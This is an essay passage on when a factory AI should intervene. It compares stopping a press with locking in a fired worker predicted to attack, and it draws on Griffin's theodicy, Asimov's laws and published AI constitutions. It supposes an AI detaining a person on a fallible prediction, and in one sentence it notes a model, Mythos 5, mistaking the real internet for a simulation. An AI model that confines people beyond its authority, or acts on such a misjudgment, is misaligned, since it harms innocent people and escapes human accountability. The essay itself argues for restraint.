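If the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the beam has to be at least 32 centimetres away. If the AI needs another 0.3 seconds to interpret the camera's picture and send its signal, it has to detect the hand at least 80 centimetres away. The system could have prevented the injury if the hand was in plain view at a metre, but not if the camera's view was blocked until the hand was 50 centimetres away. A light beam wired directly to the press triggers the stop faster, which is a good reason for factories not to rely on AI alone.

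Griffin's God has no physical means of stopping a bullet, but the AI can signal the press to stop through a cable. The signal can be very weak because the press's own brake supplies the force. Some older mechanical presses can't stop once the ram has started to come down. An AI monitoring one of those would be in much the same position as Griffin's God, but only after the stroke had begun.

Stopping the press also overrides nobody's freedom in any way that matters. The worker wants to free the part without losing a hand, and the manager loses a few minutes of production. The reasons free-will theists give for God's restraint do not apply, since people can still plan, learn and take responsibility in a factory where presses stop when someone's hand is in danger. So if the system could have stopped the press and did not, neither inability nor respect for freedom explains why.

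Griffin's argument that a God able to stop Hitler would have had to do so assumed perfect goodness and knowledge. No AI system can claim either, but the case for stopping the press does not need them, because a mistake costs so little. Suppose that a needless stop costs $200, and that we count a crushed hand as a loss of a million dollars, which is crude but errs on the side of caution. Stopping is worthwhile whenever

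probability of injury × $1,000,000 > $200,

that is, whenever the chance of an injury is above 1 in 5,000. A system could be wrong almost every time it stopped the press and still be right to stop it.

If the press stops every few minutes for no reason, someone will disconnect the system, and then it will protect nobody. Some machines are also dangerous to stop, such as a pump cooling a chemical reaction or a ventilator keeping a patient alive. The press is an easy case because it is safest when stopped.

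### The locked door

Suppose the same system also controls the factory's doors. The company has just fired a man, who is collecting his things from a storeroom. He has sent angry messages, and a camera has recorded him shouting at his supervisor and picking up a heavy wrench. The system calculates that he is likely to attack the supervisor, and it can lock him in.

The system is as able to act here as it was with the press. A lock is an aggregate, so it closes when the current reaches it. If the system leaves the door open and the man attacks his supervisor, nobody can say it was unable to prevent the attack. But there are good reasons for leaving the door open, other than inability.

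One is that the system is probably wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who behave like this would really attack someone, and the system is 99% accurate for both attackers and harmless people. Among 100,000 such people, it correctly identifies 99 of the 100 attackers, but it also wrongly identifies 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. So it would lock up about ten harmless people for every attacker. These figures are invented, but any system that tries to predict something rare has the same problem. More sensors might help, but on Griffin's view not even God could remove all doubt.

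Each of those mistakes would also be much worse than stopping the press needlessly. The system would be imprisoning an innocent man, who might die if a fire broke out. The 1911 Triangle factory fire in New York killed 146 people, many of them because they could not get through a locked door.

The man's mind remains free, as the carried child's does, but that is little comfort to him, because a lock that closes on a prediction of what he will do next treats him as a mere body. The factory's system would be handling him much as it handles a jammed part. In Footnotes2Plato's *Human Consciousness in a Cybernetic Age* (2026), Segall warns that while people describe machines as if they were human, human beings are themselves "increasingly being mechanized".

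Unlike in the press case, the system has time to try something else here. The system could warn the supervisor, call a guard or speak to the man over a loudspeaker. If it had to lock a door, it could lock the supervisor's and leave the man free to go home. Any of these might prevent the attack and would harm the man far less if the prediction was wrong.

The system also has no authority to imprison anyone. A shop's security guard who locks up a customer needs legal grounds and may have to defend them in court. The man in the storeroom could sue the company, but he could not expect the system's explanation of its actions in court to settle the matter.

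Locking a door can still be justified. If the man were running down the corridor with a knife, most people would want the system to lock the supervisor's office at once. It would then have much stronger evidence of an attack than a few angry messages, and locking him out would deprive him of nothing he had a right to. Fallibility justifies restraint only to the extent that mistakes are likely and serious. It also affects decisions to do nothing, because the system can wrongly predict that there won't be an attack.

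AI systems do have more reason for restraint than a human guard, because one flaw can cause harm at many sites. A guard who misjudges angry people does harm mostly in one building, but a model with the same flaw that runs the doors in 500 factories will make the same mistake in all of them. The flaw may also be basic. A system that mistook the factory for a simulation, as Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for one, might not think there was anyone in the storeroom to harm.

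### Developers' rules for machines that could intervene

In Isaac Asimov's stories, the First Law of Robotics forbids robots to injure people or, "through inaction", to let them come to harm. The part about inaction would require the factory's AI to stop the press. It might also require the AI to lock the man in, if it believed its own prediction. In a 2024 research project, Google DeepMind wrote a "robot constitution" based on Asimov's laws but left out the part about inaction, partly because its robots could do so little. This appeal to inability becomes less convincing as robots improve.

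Anthropic relies on a different reason in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm, and wants many limits on Claude's attempts to prevent harms it hasn't been asked to address. It also says that Claude should, for now, not report people's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious damage, and society has made no arrangements for AI whistleblowers. These reasons concern fallibility and authority, so they would still apply to a model that could lock every door in a building.

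The constitution's absolute prohibitions have the same structure. Claude must never help to attack power grids or water systems, for example, but it has no absolute duty to prevent such attacks by others. Anthropic accepts that this could sometimes lead to a worse result, but it prefers rules that Claude can always obey by declining to act. If someone's life is in danger, Claude should at least direct people to emergency services, whatever a company using it has instructed. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, similarly tells them not to act as enforcers of law or morality and to stay within the agreed scope of a task.

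Both documents are mainly about assistants and software agents, but we get sensible answers when we apply them to the factory. A company that puts an AI in charge of a press presumably wants it to protect people's hands, so stopping the ram is part of its job. Locking the storeroom is not, because nobody has asked it to detain former employees.

A harder case is an AI that the factory uses only to schedule deliveries, but which has access to the camera and the stop signal. If an accountant visiting the factory saw the worker's arm under the ram, we would want her to hit the emergency button, even though presses are outside her job. Factories put large red buttons within easy reach so that anyone can stop a machine, but they are much stricter about who may start one. The same distinction would suit AI systems, which could have broad permission to bring a machine to a safe stop and very little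 permission to restrain a person.

Emergencies often call for breaking an otherwise good rule. Griffin gives an example while explaining that the laws of nature are habits. He habitually stops at stop signs, but he would drive through one if he were rushing someone to the hospital. Most of us would approve, partly because he would look both ways and a police officer could question him afterwards. Developers who want their systems to make exceptions in emergencies have to provide something similar, such as a record of what the system detected and a person who reviews it the same day.

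### When the builders withheld the means

Suppose the engineers never connected the AI to the press. It detects the worker's arm on camera and identifies the danger, but it can't stop the ram. Its inability is real, and its excuse is as good as the one Griffin gives God. But unlike God's lack of a body, the AI's lack of a connection resulted from the engineers' decision about what to connect.

The engineers may have had a good reason not to connect the AI to the press. A light beam with its own wiring works faster than the AI, and without a connection, someone who hacked the AI could not use it to interfere with the press. If the engineers relied on such a beam and it failed unexpectedly, they contributed to the injury but may not deserve blame for it. In Griffin's terms, they are responsible but may not be indictable. If they left out both the beam and the connection to save money, they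 are indictable. The worker's employer may share the blame, for instance if a manager switched off the automatic stop because it slowed production.

If Griffin is right that computers have no power to determine themselves, the people who build an AI system can't excuse its behavior by saying that it chose to disobey them, the way parents can say that their children resisted them.

Developers can plead that they did not know what their AI would do, but not that it resisted them. They build a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on examples and tests, rather than by writing out its behavior line by line, so it may behave unexpectedly in a situation that the tests did not cover. A company that sells a new chemical without knowing what it does when heated can't excuse an explosion by saying that the chemical was unpredictable, because it should have heated some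 first or told customers to keep it cold. If Griffin is wrong and some AI systems do determine themselves a little, their developers are more like parents, but parents who left a child in charge of a press would still bear much of the responsibility for any harm.

Sometimes the builders are right to withhold the means. If they give the AI no control over the door locks, it can't imprison anyone by mistake, but it also can't stop the rare man who is about to attack someone. The builders have to defend this as a policy. On the invented figures above, they would spare about ten harmless people from confinement for each attacker they failed to stop, and a guard could still deal with the attacker. That is a good defence as long as there is a guard. If the company sends the night guards home because an AI is watching the cameras, nobody in the building will be able to stop an attack, and the company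 will have caused that inability itself.
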